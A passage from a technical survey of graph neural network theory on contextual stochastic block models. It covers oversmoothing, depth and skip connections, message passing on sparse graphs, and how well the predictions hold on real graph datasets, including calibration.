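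How well the Gaussian calculations hold depends on the average degree D. In *A CLT for Polynomial GNNs on Community-Based Graphs*, Vinas and Amini (2025) prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the representations of a class approach a single Gaussian if D grows with the number of nodes n but more slowly than n. Their simulations show that this growth is necessary, because when D is fixed the distribution keeps the same non-Gaussian shape as the graph gets larger.

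They also give the limiting centres and covariances for networks that sum over neighbours k times without dividing by each node's own number of links. For two classes centred on ±ζ, these formulas give class centres at ±γᵏζ and noise of γᵏ⁻¹ζ/√D. Their ratio is λ at every depth, so depth does no harm in this limit. Adding a constant b to every feature leaves the signal unchanged, but the noise then tends to b/√D as k grows, because nodes with more links collect more copies of b. The ratio therefore falls like γᵏ. Oversmoothing here comes entirely from the features' common offset, and subtracting their mean before summing would avoid it.

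Vinas and Amini find that, with several classes and features, the class centres and the main directions of the noise both collapse towards the same low-dimensional subspace, usually a line. This is worse than the centres merging alone, because the noise then lies along the direction in which the classes still differ.

### A deep linear network calculated exactly

The guarantees above contain unknown constants, so they can't say whether four steps beat two on a given graph. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025) calculate the accuracy itself, by extending the one-step calculation of the last section to K steps. Their network computes

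$$h=\left(\bar A+c_K I\right)\cdots\left(\bar A+c_1 I\right)Xw .$$

Here Ā is the adjacency matrix after subtracting its average entry, which removes the constant component, and dividing by √D. The number c_k is the strength of the skip (residual) connection at step k.

Training adjusts only w, whereas an ordinary GCN has a weight matrix in every layer. Exact calculations with several layers of trained weights are not yet possible, and even a two-layer fully connected network with no graph is a major research topic. Training only w also isolates the effect of the averaging, but it means that these results do not cover the training failures that Wu and colleagues observed.

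The calculation again uses the replica method, with K by K matrices of the correlations between representations at different steps. Its predictions match simulations to within statistical error. As with one step, very strong regularisation gave the best accuracy for K up to 3, and the choice of loss hardly mattered.

Without skip connections the accuracy has an explicit formula. For a directed graph with α = 4 and 10% of the labels, it gives:

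| Averaging steps | λ = 0.7, μ = 1 | λ = 1.5, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.0% | 66.1% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 54.1% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 53.1% | 86.8% |
| no limit | 50% | 86.8% |

On the informative graph, going too deep costs a fraction of a point. On the noisy graph every step does damage, though slowly.

In the limit, the output is proportional to the leading eigenvector of Ā whatever the weights are, so the features no longer matter. The network then performs spectral clustering, splitting the nodes by the signs of that eigenvector. Its accuracy is Φ(√(λ² − 1)) for λ above 1 and 50% below. Skip connections of constant strength lead to the same limit, because adding cI to Ā raises all its eigenvalues by c without changing the eigenvectors or their order.

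### Skip connections that grow with depth

The way out is to let the skip connections grow in proportion to the number of steps. Set every c_k to K/t for a fixed number t. Up to a scale factor, which doesn't affect the predicted classes, the K steps then multiply the features by

$$\left(I+\frac{t}{K}\bar A\right)^{K}\;\longrightarrow\;e^{t\bar A}.$$

A component with eigenvalue ω is multiplied by e^{tω}, so its weight relative to the others stays finite as K grows. Duranthon and Zdeborová call t the diffusion time. At t = 0 the network classifies nodes from their features alone, and as t goes to infinity it becomes spectral clustering again.

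The best t lies in between. It tends to zero as the graph becomes uninformative and is smaller when the features are stronger. A little diffusion always helps if λ is not zero, even when the features carry no class signal, though t must be negative for a heterophilic graph. With t tuned, accuracy rose with K in every setting tested, and about 16 steps came close to the limit unless t was large. On this model, more depth does not hurt accuracy if the skip connections are scaled to match.

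The other improvement, for directed graphs, is to merge the two directions of the links, which raises λ by a factor of √2. For the two signal strengths in the last section, again with α = 4 and 10% of the labels, the formulas give:

| | λ = 0.5, μ = 1 | λ = 1.5, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, best self-loop | 60% | 86% |
| No limit on steps, constant skip connections | 50% | 87% |
| The same, directions merged | 50% | 97% |
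| No limit on steps, growing skip connections, directions merged | 64% | 98% |
| Bayes-optimal | 65% | 99% |

The network is within about one point of the optimum in both cases, whereas one step with the best self-loop was 5 and 13 points short. An undirected graph has nothing to merge, and the same formulas apply with its own λ.

Duranthon and Zdeborová report that the network's accuracy is at most a few points below the optimum across the range where labels are needed (λ² + μ²/α < 1). The gap is much larger when the features are strong and the graph is weak. In the extreme case of λ = 0, μ = 4 and α = 4, the network can do no better than ignore the graph. With 10% of the labels, this gives 70% accuracy, while the optimum is 79%, and more averaging can't close the gap.

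In practice one would also have to choose t on validation nodes, and with few labels the choice would be noisy.

### What counts as oversmoothing

These papers define oversmoothing differently, which explains some of their apparent disagreements. Wu and colleagues consider two definitions based on accuracy. A network oversmooths under the first if it is deeper than the most accurate depth, and under the second if it is so deep that it does worse than a classifier that doesn't use the graph. In the table for λ = 1.5, ten steps count as oversmoothing under the first definition, because accuracy is 0.3 points below its peak, but not under the second, because accuracy is still more than 20 points higher than with the features alone.

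Duranthon and Zdeborová instead call a network oversmoothed when its output no longer contains information from the features. By this standard the same network is completely oversmoothed in the limit, although it classifies 87% of the nodes correctly. They also apply the standard to corrected convolutions, whose accuracy at large depth does not depend on the features. Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis say these convolutions avoid oversmoothing, because their accuracy doesn't fall.

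In a third usage, found in *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth* (2024), a GCN oversmooths if the distances between its node representations shrink exponentially with depth towards a common value. The paper finds that GCNs with infinitely many hidden units and random weights oversmooth under typical initialisation, but not when the weight variance is large enough. Linear classifiers trained on the outputs of finite networks confirmed that in the latter case the representations stay informative at large depth. On the CSBM, however, distances can shrink without the classes becoming harder to tell apart. In the earlier example with 10,000 nodes, the distance between the class centres shrank by a factor of fifty in ten steps, while the share of nodes that a well-placed threshold classifies correctly rose from 60% to 99%.

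*Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing* (2025) also measures distances, and finds that oversmoothing increases with both the number of averaging steps and the number of trained weight matrices. It proposes choosing these numbers separately, so that a network can use information from distant nodes without training a matrix for every step. The network of Duranthon and Zdeborová is the extreme case, with any number of steps and a single layer of weights.

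## Graphs with few links per node

The results on depth in the last section need D to grow with n, because the arguments behind them rely on every node having close to D neighbours and close to the average mix of classes among them. If D stays at 3 as the graph grows, the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution with mean 3. About 5% of nodes have no links, 15% have one and 8% have six or more. Averaging over neighbours cuts the feature noise by a factor of at least 2.4 for nodes with six or more links, but does not cut it for nodes with only one.

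### A node's surroundings as a random tree

Sparse graphs are also simpler because, when n is large, the surroundings of a random node look like a random tree. About Dᵏ nodes lie k steps away, and any two of them share a link with a probability of order 1/n, so for a fixed k the probability of finding a loop tends to zero as n grows. Every node in the tree has a Poisson-distributed number of children with mean D, and each child independently has its parent's class with probability (1 + γ)/2.

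Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023), in *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*, use this tree to define the error of a classifier that uses only the nodes within ℓ steps. They prove that nearly all neighbourhoods have no loops up to a distance of log n/(4 log D), which is only two steps for 10,000 nodes and D = 3. They also hold the number of features fixed as n grows. This makes the class distributions easy to estimate, so their analysis treats them as known. A node's own features then always provide some evidence, and the detection threshold λ² + μ²/α = 1 does not apply.

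### What a node k steps away contributes

Let t be a node's expected class given only its own features, that is, the probability of class +1 minus that of class −1. For Gaussian features, t = tanh(ζs), where s is the node's feature value along the class direction v.

Now take a node k steps from the root, the node to be classified. The classes at the two ends of a link agree with probability (1 + γ)/2, so their product is γ on average. The links along a path are independent, which makes the average product over k steps γᵏ. If one knew only the distant node's features, the root's expected class would be γᵏt. An expected class of e corresponds to log-odds of log((1 + e)/(1 − e)), or 2·artanh(e), so the distant node contributes

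$$M_k=2\,\mathrm{artanh}\left(\gamma^k t\right)=\log\frac{1+\gamma^k t}{1-\gamma^k t}.$$

The classifier adds up these messages from all nodes within ℓ steps and predicts the sign of the sum. For k = 0 the message is the node's own log-odds, and for k = 1 it is the Bayesian rule for a neighbour from the section on nonlinear layers. However clear another node's features are, its message cannot exceed a limit that shrinks with distance. With γ = 0.6 the limits are 1.39, 0.75 and 0.44 for one, two and three steps.

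Baranwal and colleagues define γ with an absolute value, which would give messages from nodes at odd distances the wrong sign in a heterophilic graph. Their derivation works with the signed γ.

They also turn the rule into a network for any number of classes. An ordinary neural network first converts each node's features into a score for every class. A trained matrix describes how often nodes from each pair of classes link, and its kth power converts the scores of nodes k steps away into messages. How far the network collects information therefore doesn't depend on the number of trained layers.

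### The rule on five nodes

We can compare the rule with belief propagation on the tree from the section on the best possible accuracy, where γ = 0.6. D and E are both labelled +1 and are linked to A only through B. A known label means t = 1 or t = −1.

| Node | Steps from A | t | γᵏt | Message to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| B | 1 | −0.46 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| C | 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
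| D | 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

With one layer the sum is −0.59, as before. With two layers it is 0.92, which favours class +1.

Belief propagation gave 0.89, which is exact. The message rule's result differs slightly because the evidence from D and E reaches A only through B. Belief propagation combines everything known about B, then discounts the total once for the uncertain link between A and B. The message rule discounts each node separately and adds the results, as if the classes of B, D and E were independent given A's class. The classes of direct neighbours are independent in this way, so the rule is exact for one layer and approximate for two or more.

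### Between a features-only classifier and a convolution

As γ goes to 0, every message except the node's own vanishes, and the classifier uses only the node's own features. As γ goes to 1, so does γᵏ, and each node contributes its full log-odds of 2ζs. The rule is then a convolution that adds the features of all nodes within ℓ steps with equal weight. For weak features and any γ in between, the message from a node k steps away is close to 2γᵏζs. A neighbour's feature then has γ times the weight of the node's own, and a feature two steps away has γ² times the weight. The ratio of γ between a neighbour and the node itself is the same as for the best self-loop in a trained linear GCN.

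To find the error for Gaussian features, take a root of class +1. Its own log-odds are 2ζ² + 2ζg, where g is a standard Gaussian variable. Dividing the sum of all messages by 2ζ gives the error

$$\Pr\left[\zeta+g+\frac{1}{2\zeta}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\;\sum_{j\ \text{at distance}\ k}M_k(x_j)<0\right].$$

The number of messages is random too. If aₖ nodes at distance k belong to the root's class and bₖ to the other, then aₖ is Poisson with mean D((1 + γ)aₖ₋₁ + (1 − γ)bₖ₋₁)/2, and bₖ is Poisson with the mean given by swapping a and b in this expression. The formula has no closed form, but a computer can estimate its value by drawing random trees.

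A GCN with one averaging step and a self-loop is simpler. Given its neighbours' classes, a node's error is

$$\Phi\left(-\zeta\,\frac{1+a_1-b_1}{\sqrt{1+a_1+b_1}}\right),$$

and the GCN's overall error is the average over a₁ and b₁. The formula of Baranwal and colleagues has |a₁ − b₁| in the numerator, which is a mistake. Consider a node with three neighbours, all from the other class, and ζ = 1. With the absolute value, its error would be 2%. In fact the sum of the features points to the wrong class, and the error is 84%.

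The next table compares the two methods for D = 3 and ζ = 0.6. The GCN column comes from the corrected formula.

| γ | κ = γ²D | Features only | GCN, one step | Message rule, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27.4% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| 0.467 | 0.65 | 27.4% | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| 0.867 | 2.25 | 27.4% | 15.7% | 15.6% |

When the graph carries no signal, averaging makes classification much worse, whereas the message rule does no harm. At γ = 0.867 the two perform almost equally well, as expected from the limit γ → 1.

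Whether a single averaging step helps depends on the feature signal as well as the graph signal, as it did in the condition for dense graphs. Baranwal and colleagues state that a GCN beats all methods that ignore the graph once the graph signal passes a threshold, which they identify with the Kesten–Stigum threshold κ = 1. But a GCN can beat the features alone when κ is below 1, as in the second row, and do worse than them when κ is above 1. With D = 4, γ = 0.6 and ζ = 2, κ is 1.44 and the GCN's error is about 5.5%, against 2.3% for the features alone.

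In simulations on graphs of 10,000 nodes with four features each, the message rule, using weights from the formula, was more accurate than both a GCN and a network that used only the features. In *Statistical Foundations for Learning on Graphs*, Baranwal (2024) instead trained the weights by gradient descent, which recovered both the class direction and the link parameter on two-class graphs.

The same thesis compares AMP-BP with a trained network that uses information from up to five steps away, on graphs of 1,000 nodes with 500 features. At ζ = 1 and γ = 0.3, the network classified 91.6% of nodes correctly and AMP-BP 84.8%. With weak features, at ζ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, the network classified 78.8% correctly and AMP-BP 87.8%. The comparison is uneven because the network learned from labels, whereas the thesis uses the version of AMP-BP by Deshpande and colleagues, which was designed for data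 without labels. However, AMP-BP uses the whole graph to classify each node, which probably matters most when single features are weak.

### What each further layer adds

Baranwal (2026), in *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs*, studies how the rule's error changes with the number of layers ℓ. The weights are set from the true γ and the true feature distributions rather than learned, so the results concern the information available at each distance, not whether a network would learn to use it.

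About Dᵏ nodes lie at distance k. On average, those in the root's class outnumber the others by (γD)ᵏ, because each step multiplies the number of nodes by D and the surplus by γD. Each message has a typical size proportional to γᵏ. The layer's total signal is therefore proportional to

$$\gamma^k\,(\gamma D)^k=\left(\gamma^2 D\right)^k=\kappa^k ,$$

and its noise to γᵏ√(Dᵏ), or κ^{k/2}. Each layer multiplies the signal by κ and the noise by √κ. For D = 3 this gives:

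| Distance | Nodes | Surplus, γ = 0.467 | κᵏ, κ = 0.65 | Surplus, γ = 0.867 | κᵏ, κ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 | 0.28 | 17.6 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 3.8 | 0.18 | 45.8 | 25.6 |

In the noisier graph the surplus still grows with distance, but the messages weaken faster than it grows.

For κ below 1, Baranwal proved that the errors at depth ℓ and at any greater depth differ by at most a constant times κ^{(ℓ+1)/3}, so extra layers eventually make little difference. Because the constant is large, the theorem guarantees an error within one percentage point of its final value only from layer 45 when κ = 0.65 and ζ = 0.6. In simulations, the error had practically settled after two or three layers.

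For κ above 1, the theorem gives an upper bound on the error that falls quickly towards 16/(κ − 1) as layers are added. The bound is informative only if this limit is below 1, which requires κ above 17. Since κ is always smaller than D, the graph needs more than 17 links per node, several times as many as Cora has. The bound is loose partly because the proof counts every node with an unlucky mix of classes nearby as misclassified, even though the node's own features could still give the right answer. For sparser graphs, the evidence that depth helps comes from simulations.

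Baranwal ran these on 400,000 random trees per setting, with D = 3 and ζ = 0.6:

| | κ = 0.65 | κ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Message rule, one layer | 23.0% | 15.6% |
| Message rule, best depth | 22.2% (two layers) | 7.0% (four layers) |
| Message rule, six layers | 23.7% | 7.5% |
| Belief propagation, six layers | 21.4% | 4.9% |

At D = 10, with γ adjusted to keep κ the same, the curves had a similar shape, which suggests that κ matters more than D or γ separately. However, the threshold is not visible at ordinary depths. The error curves for κ = 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 were nearly the same over the first eight layers.

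The tree values closely approximate the error on finite graphs. On 12 graphs of 20,000 nodes, the rule's average error was within 0.2 percentage points of the tree value at every depth up to six. At D = 3, a six-step neighbourhood contains about 1,100 nodes and is no longer quite a tree, so the agreement extends well beyond the distance for which Baranwal and colleagues proved that loops are rare.

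### The floor from isolated nodes

No depth can help the fraction e⁻ᴰ of nodes that have no links. On these, no classifier can do better than the features-only error of Φ(−ζ). The error of any classifier that looks at a fixed neighbourhood is therefore at least

$$e^{-D}\,\Phi(-\zeta).$$

For D = 3 and ζ = 1 this is 0.050 × 0.159, or about 0.8%. At D = 10 it is less than one node in 100,000, which is why the floor does not appear in the theory of dense graphs.

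The best achievable error is higher than the floor because nodes with few links are also hard to classify. At D = 3, 15% of nodes have a single neighbour. Even if that neighbour's class were known for certain, Bayes' rule would misclassify 11% of these nodes when γ = 0.6 and ζ = 1. This would add 1.7 percentage points and raise the floor to 2.5%.

### Why the rule can get worse with depth

In both columns of the simulation table, six layers do worse than two or four. The message rule counts some evidence more than once. Suppose A has one neighbour B, and B has five other neighbours, all labelled +1. With γ = 0.6, each of the five sends A a message of 0.75, and together the messages give odds of 43 to 1 that A is in class +1. But the labels are evidence about A only through B. Even if B were certainly in class +1, A would share its class with probability 80%, so the odds cannot exceed 4 to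 1. If A's own features favour class −1 at odds of 7 to 1, then −1 is the better prediction, but the rule predicts +1.

Baranwal gives an example in which this overcounting outweighs any benefit from the extra layers. It has D = 3, γ = 0.55 and a two-valued feature. The error is 2.5% from the feature alone, 2.3% with one layer, 3.9% with two and 7.6% with three. These numbers come from a computation with a proven error bound, so sampling noise cannot explain the increase.

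The example also contradicts the main theorem of the 2023 paper, that the ℓ-layer rule is the best of all classifiers that use the features and distances of the nodes within ℓ steps. For ℓ = 2, the one-layer rule is one of these classifiers, since it can ignore the outer nodes, and it makes fewer errors than the two-layer rule. The proof relies on the false assumption that the classes of all the nodes are independent given the root's class, so the optimality claim holds only for one layer.

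The expected error of exact belief propagation cannot rise with depth. With ℓ layers, the algorithm computes the root's true class probabilities given everything within ℓ steps, and no classifier with the same information has a lower expected error. Another layer adds information, which an optimal classifier can ignore. In the simulations, the error never rose with depth beyond statistical noise.

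The harm from extra layers grows with the feature signal. At κ = 0.65 and ζ = 0.9, the rule's error rose from 14.2% at two layers to 17.8% at six. Near κ = 1, with ζ = 0.6, it rose from about 19% to about 25% by the eighth layer, most of the way back to the 27.4% error from the features alone. For κ below 1, the theorem gives only a loose bound on this increase. A trained network might learn to give distant nodes less weight than the formula does, which would have an effect similar to skip connections, but the analysis does not cover this.

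Belief propagation also settles on its predictions in fewer layers than the message rule. Baranwal measured how often one more layer changes the predicted class. At κ = 0.65, each layer multiplied this probability by about 0.81 for the message rule, close to √κ, and by 0.55 for belief propagation. Strong evidence in the middle of a path pushes a message towards its limit, so a change further out has little effect on the root. Baranwal's non-rigorous calculation accounts for this by replacing κ with a smaller effective ratio, and predicts a factor of 0.56. At κ = 2.25 and ζ = 0.6 the effective ratio is 0.36, so belief propagation should settle within a few layers there too, even though the graph is well above the threshold.

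## How far the predictions hold on real graphs

The simulations that support the theory draw their graphs from the block model itself. They check the calculations, but not whether the model resembles real data. Real graphs break its assumptions in at least five ways:

| The block model assumes | In many real graphs | Effect on the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Given the classes, features are independent of links | Linked papers share words beyond those typical of their topic | Averaging removes less noise than predicted |
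| Every node expects the same number of links | Some nodes have hundreds of links and many have one or two | Nodes with few links gain little from averaging |
| One edge signal γ applies to all nodes | Some nodes in a homophilic graph link mostly to other classes | One set of weights cannot suit both kinds of node |
| Few triangles | Two neighbours of a node often link to each other | A second step reaches fewer new nodes and counts some evidence twice |
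| Classes of equal size | One class may hold nearly all the nodes | The share of links within a class no longer measures γ |

### Features that depend on the links

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution*, imposed the first assumption on real graphs by shuffling feature vectors among nodes of the same class, separately within the training, validation and test sets. Shuffling preserves the links, the labels and the set of features in each class, so it should not change the accuracy of a features-only network or of label propagation, and it didn't. The accuracy of a GCN rose as they shuffled more nodes.

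They repeated this on 24 graphs with GCNII, a deep GCN that mixes the initial features back in at every layer. Accuracy improved on all 12 homophilic graphs, by 4 points on average and by 10 on Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora. GPR-GNN and an attention network showed similar trends.

Part of the explanation is that averaging removes less noise when the noise is correlated across neighbours. If the noise terms of any two neighbours have correlation c, the variance of the average over D neighbours is proportional to (1 + (D − 1)c)/D instead of 1/D. With 20 neighbours and c = 0.1, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 2.6 rather than 4.5. Shuffling removes most of this correlation. Features and links also tend to fail on the same papers, since a paper on the border of two topics may have both unusual words and unusual citations. After the shuffle, each source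 makes as many errors as before, but probably on different nodes, so a network that combines the two can correct more of them.

Lee and colleagues measured the dependence by subtracting the class mean from each node's features, then comparing the node's distance to its neighbours with its distance to random nodes. The score runs from −1 to 1. Its absolute value averaged only 0.06 over the 24 graphs, and 23 of them scored below 0.13. A small score evidently doesn't mean a small effect on accuracy, perhaps because distances between vectors with thousands of entries differ little in any case.

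They also built this dependence into the CSBM by letting nodes prefer neighbours with similar or dissimilar features within each class. They proved that, with a single feature and D proportional to n, the error after one averaging step is lowest when there is no preference and rises with a preference for either similar or dissimilar neighbours. Simulations with 10,000 nodes and 20 links per node showed the same pattern, as did a version in which the number of links per node followed a power law.

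The CSBM formulas are therefore too optimistic about homophilic graphs. On heterophilic graphs the shuffle changed little, with an average gain of half a point, and on Roman-Empire accuracy fell steadily. The nodes of Roman-Empire are the words of a Wikipedia article, linked by word order and grammar. The features of neighbouring words presumably carry information about a word beyond its class. The shuffle destroys this information, which the CSBM does not model.

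### Uneven links, triangles and unequal classes

*GraphPFN* (Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues, 2025) gives statistics for eight industrial graphs. The average number of links per node ranges from 3.75 in a road network to 461 in a graph of shop products. The clustering coefficient, the chance that two neighbours of a node link to each other, ranges from 0.00 to 0.27.

Averaging over neighbours can lose almost all its benefit when some nodes have many more neighbours than others. When γ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.5, the features alone classify 69.1% of nodes correctly, and averaging over neighbours raises this to 71.3% if every node has exactly four. If half the nodes have one neighbour and half have seven, the mean number of neighbours is still four, but accuracy is 61.5% for the first half and 77.0% for the second, or 69.2% overall.

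Triangles are common in graphs such as Tolokers, where nodes are crowd workers and two workers are linked if they worked on the same task. Tolokers has 88 links per node and a clustering coefficient of 0.23. In a two-class block model this coefficient is at most 2D/n, so a block model graph matching both figures would need fewer than 800 nodes. For a given node in Tolokers, about 20 of a typical neighbour's 87 other links go to the node's other neighbours. Belief propagation treats the routes to a node as separate, but in Tolokers many of them overlap.

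Unequal class sizes mainly distort the estimate of γ. In Questions, a graph of users of a question-answering site, 84% of links stay within a class. This is not evidence of homophily, because about 97% of the users belong to one class and random links would stay within a class 94% of the time. The formula for two balanced classes would still give γ = 0.68. In Tolokers, 59% of links stay within a class. The balanced formula gives γ = 0.18, while the measure that Eremeev and colleagues use, which corrects for class sizes, gives 0.10. With 88 links per node, these values give κ = 2.9 and κ = 0.9, on opposite sides of the threshold.

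### Nodes that differ from the majority

The share of links within a class is an average over the whole graph. In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated this share for each node and compared a GCN with features-only networks across nodes with different shares. On Pubmed and on ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph, the GCN did better than the features-only networks on nodes whose neighbours mostly share their class, and worse on nodes with at most 40% of their neighbours in their own class. The pattern was mostly reversed on the heterophilic graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, though duplicated nodes make those two graphs unreliable.

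To analyse this, they extended the CSBM to two groups of nodes within each class, one homophilic and one heterophilic, with the same expected number of links. Averaging over neighbours moves the two groups' centres in opposite directions, so a classifier fitted to the larger group misclassifies most of the smaller one. If 80% of nodes have γ = 0.6 and 20% have γ = −0.6, with D = 20 and ζ = 0.5, a classifier using neighbour averages is correct for 89% of the first group and 11% of the second, or 74% overall. A model that gives every node the average γ of 0.36 would predict 77%.

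However, a mixture of neighbourhoods alone does not mean that a graph departs from the CSBM, because the model also produces one by chance. In a two-class block model with Pubmed's 4.5 links per node and 80% of links within a class, about 13% of nodes with at least one link would have at most half of their neighbours in their own class.

In Mao and colleagues' hardest test, models are trained on the majority kind of node and tested on the minority kind. On Pubmed, the GCN's accuracy fell from 89.2% on a random split to 51.0%, while a features-only network got 68.4% and GCNII got 67.8%. On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN fell from 73.0% to 34.9%, close to the features-only network's 33.2%. The test nodes are chosen because their neighbours are misleading, so a GCN would lose accuracy on them even if the CSBM were exactly right.

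The features-only result is more informative. In the CSBM, choosing nodes by their neighbours' classes cannot affect how well their own features classify them. But *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024) reports 87.7% accuracy for a features-only network on Pubmed, 19 points above the result on the minority nodes. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that papers with unusual citations also have unusual words, a dependence that the feature shuffle removes.

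Mao and colleagues also proved a bound on the error for each group of test nodes. The bound grows with the difference in homophily between that group and the training nodes, and with the distance between their averaged features. When they sorted test nodes by the sum of the two differences, the accuracy of five networks fell from the closest fifth to the most distant. When they sorted by either difference alone, accuracy showed no clear trend among the closest three fifths on some of the graphs.

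### Measuring signal and noise on the actual graph

One can also drop the block model and keep only its account of the features. *Limits of message passing for node classification* treats each feature vector as a class signal, plus noise at the node, plus a shift common to all nodes. It then calculates how strongly a network's output responds to each of the three, given the actual links. For a linear network that averages once over a node's neighbours, with no common shift, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance at a node with a neighbours in one class and b in the other changes by the factor

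$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{a+b}.$$

In simulations with 500 nodes and 10 links per node, this kind of calculation correctly predicted whether a GCN would beat a features-only network for 80% to 90% of nodes. On real graphs, the average predicted ratio rose with GCN accuracy, except on Chameleon and Squirrel.

However, the measure gives the same factor of 4 to a node with four neighbours in its own class and a node with four neighbours in the other class, although a classifier fitted to a homophilic graph will get the second one wrong. Mao and colleagues found that GCNs fail on nodes of this second kind. The calculation also needs the true classes of all nodes, so it is more useful for explaining accuracy afterwards than for predicting it.

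In the paper's second experiment, a GCN first predicts the class of every node in a real graph. The method then replaces all the links with new ones drawn from a block model, in which each predicted class links only to itself or to one other class, and trains a GCN on the new graph.

| Graph | GCN on the real links | GCN on the redrawn links |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.47% | 87.45% |
| Citeseer | 74.55% | 73.53% |
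| Pubmed | 85.11% | 85.17% |
| Actor | 25.95% | 30.79% |

The new links contain only the first network's predictions, so the second network can do little except repeat them. The result shows that a GCN can do without every real link, including the triangles, once it has class predictions made from those links. It does not show that Cora's original links resemble the random links of a block model. The gain on Actor also has a simpler explanation. A features-only network gets 34.7% there in *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily*, so using even the redrawn graph is probably worse than using no graph.

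### Predicting confidence

The CSBM also makes predictions about a network's confidence. A network is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The standard correction for a miscalibrated network divides all its log-odds by one number, called the temperature, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives how the confidence of a linear GCN goes wrong when the network meets a new graph. Suppose the network is calibrated on a two-class graph with edge signal γ, and the new graph has the same number of links per node and edge signal γ′. The true log-odds of a prediction are then the reported log-odds multiplied by

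$$\frac{\gamma'\,\bigl(1+\zeta^2(1-\gamma^2)\bigr)}{\gamma\,\bigl(1+\zeta^2(1-\gamma'^2)\bigr)}.$$

The terms in brackets are the feature noise plus the noise from the neighbours' random classes, as in the condition for averaging to help. For ζ = 1, γ = 0.6 and γ′ = 0.3, the factor is 0.43, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 72% of the time. The best temperature is one over this factor. Across simulated graphs, its correlation with the temperature fitted to the true labels was 0.99.

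Bahi used five real graphs with between 5% and 84% of links within a class and added noise to the test features. The theory predicts that this makes a network more overconfident, and on all five graphs confidence rose relative to accuracy as the noise increased. Fitting one temperature to the test labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 0.007 and 0.024. This supports the theory only weakly, because a temperature fitted to the test labels often works well for classifiers that have nothing to do with graphs, and Bahi did not insert measured values of γ and ζ into the formula. Bahi's method for choosing the temperature without labels failed on Amazon-ratings, a graph of products, where it estimated 81% accuracy when the true figure was 38%, and the gap rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

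Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, use the same model but reach a different recommendation. If nodes differ in local homophily, each needs its own temperature, which for strongly homophilic nodes is inversely proportional to the node's own edge signal. This is consistent with Bahi's proof that one temperature is best when every node undergoes the same shift. Given the results of Mao and colleagues, it is more realistic to assume that local homophily varies between nodes.

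On 18 real graphs, Tae and colleagues' method had an average calibration error of 4.79%, against 6.04% for a single temperature. A method that adjusts the temperature by each prediction's uncertainty and ignores the graph got 5.37%, so local homophily accounts for perhaps half of the improvement. On Roman-Empire, their method did worse than a single temperature, with an error of 4.36% against 2.64%. The direction of the law carries over to real graphs better than its exact form. Tae and colleagues chose the exponent separately for each dataset, and fixing it at the theoretical value of 1 raised the average error by 1.10 points, nearly as much as the whole gain over a single temperature. They attribute this to errors in estimating local homophily, which reduced the fitted exponent from 1.01 to 0.18 in their simulations.

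### An illustration with κ

Published statistics are enough for a rough estimate of κ = γ²D on a real graph. The estimates below use the edge signal for several classes from the section on depth, which assumes that links across classes spread evenly over the other classes. The assumptions behind κ fail to some degree on all of these graphs, so the estimates illustrate the theory rather than test it. The Cora accuracies come from Kipf and Welling, and the other rows use *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily*.

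| Graph | Classes | Links within a class | D | κ | Features only | GCN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 81% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 55.1% | 81.5% | +26.4 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 80% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 87.7% | 87.7% | 0.0 |
| Blog | 6 | 40% | 66 | 5.2 | 93.1% | 77.3% | −15.8 |
| Amazon-ratings | 5 | 38% | 7.6 | 0.39 | 42.3% | 45.0% | +2.7 |
| Squirrel, cleaned | 5 | 21% | 42 | 0.003 | 34.0% | 37.1% | +3.1 |
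| Roman-Empire | 18 | 5% | 2.9 | 0.0002 | 62.1% | 36.2% | −25.9 |

The predictions seem to hold well on Cora and Roman-Empire. On Cora, κ is well above 1 and the GCN gains 26 points, while on Roman-Empire κ is nearly zero and the GCN loses 26 points.

The theory fits the other rows less well. Pubmed has nearly the same κ as Cora, but the GCN gains nothing over features alone. Much of the difference must come from the labels, since Cora's row uses only 140 and features alone do poorly with so few. But a two-class CSBM with Pubmed's γ and D, and features that give 87.7% accuracy on their own, still predicts about 94% after one averaging step with a self-loop. Dependence between features and links is a plausible reason the GCN doesn't achieve this gain.

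Blog, a network of bloggers, has the highest κ in the table, and averaging lowers accuracy on it by 16 points. The condition for averaging to help also depends on the features, and features that separate six classes with 93% accuracy correspond to a ζ of about 2.1 between any two classes. At that strength the condition predicts roughly no change, so the prediction is still wrong by a large margin.

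The prediction for Squirrel errs in the other direction, because κ implies no gain and there is a small one. Squirrel's classes are levels of web traffic, and popular pages may have more links. In the CSBM, a node's number of links is unrelated to its class, so κ does not account for such a difference.

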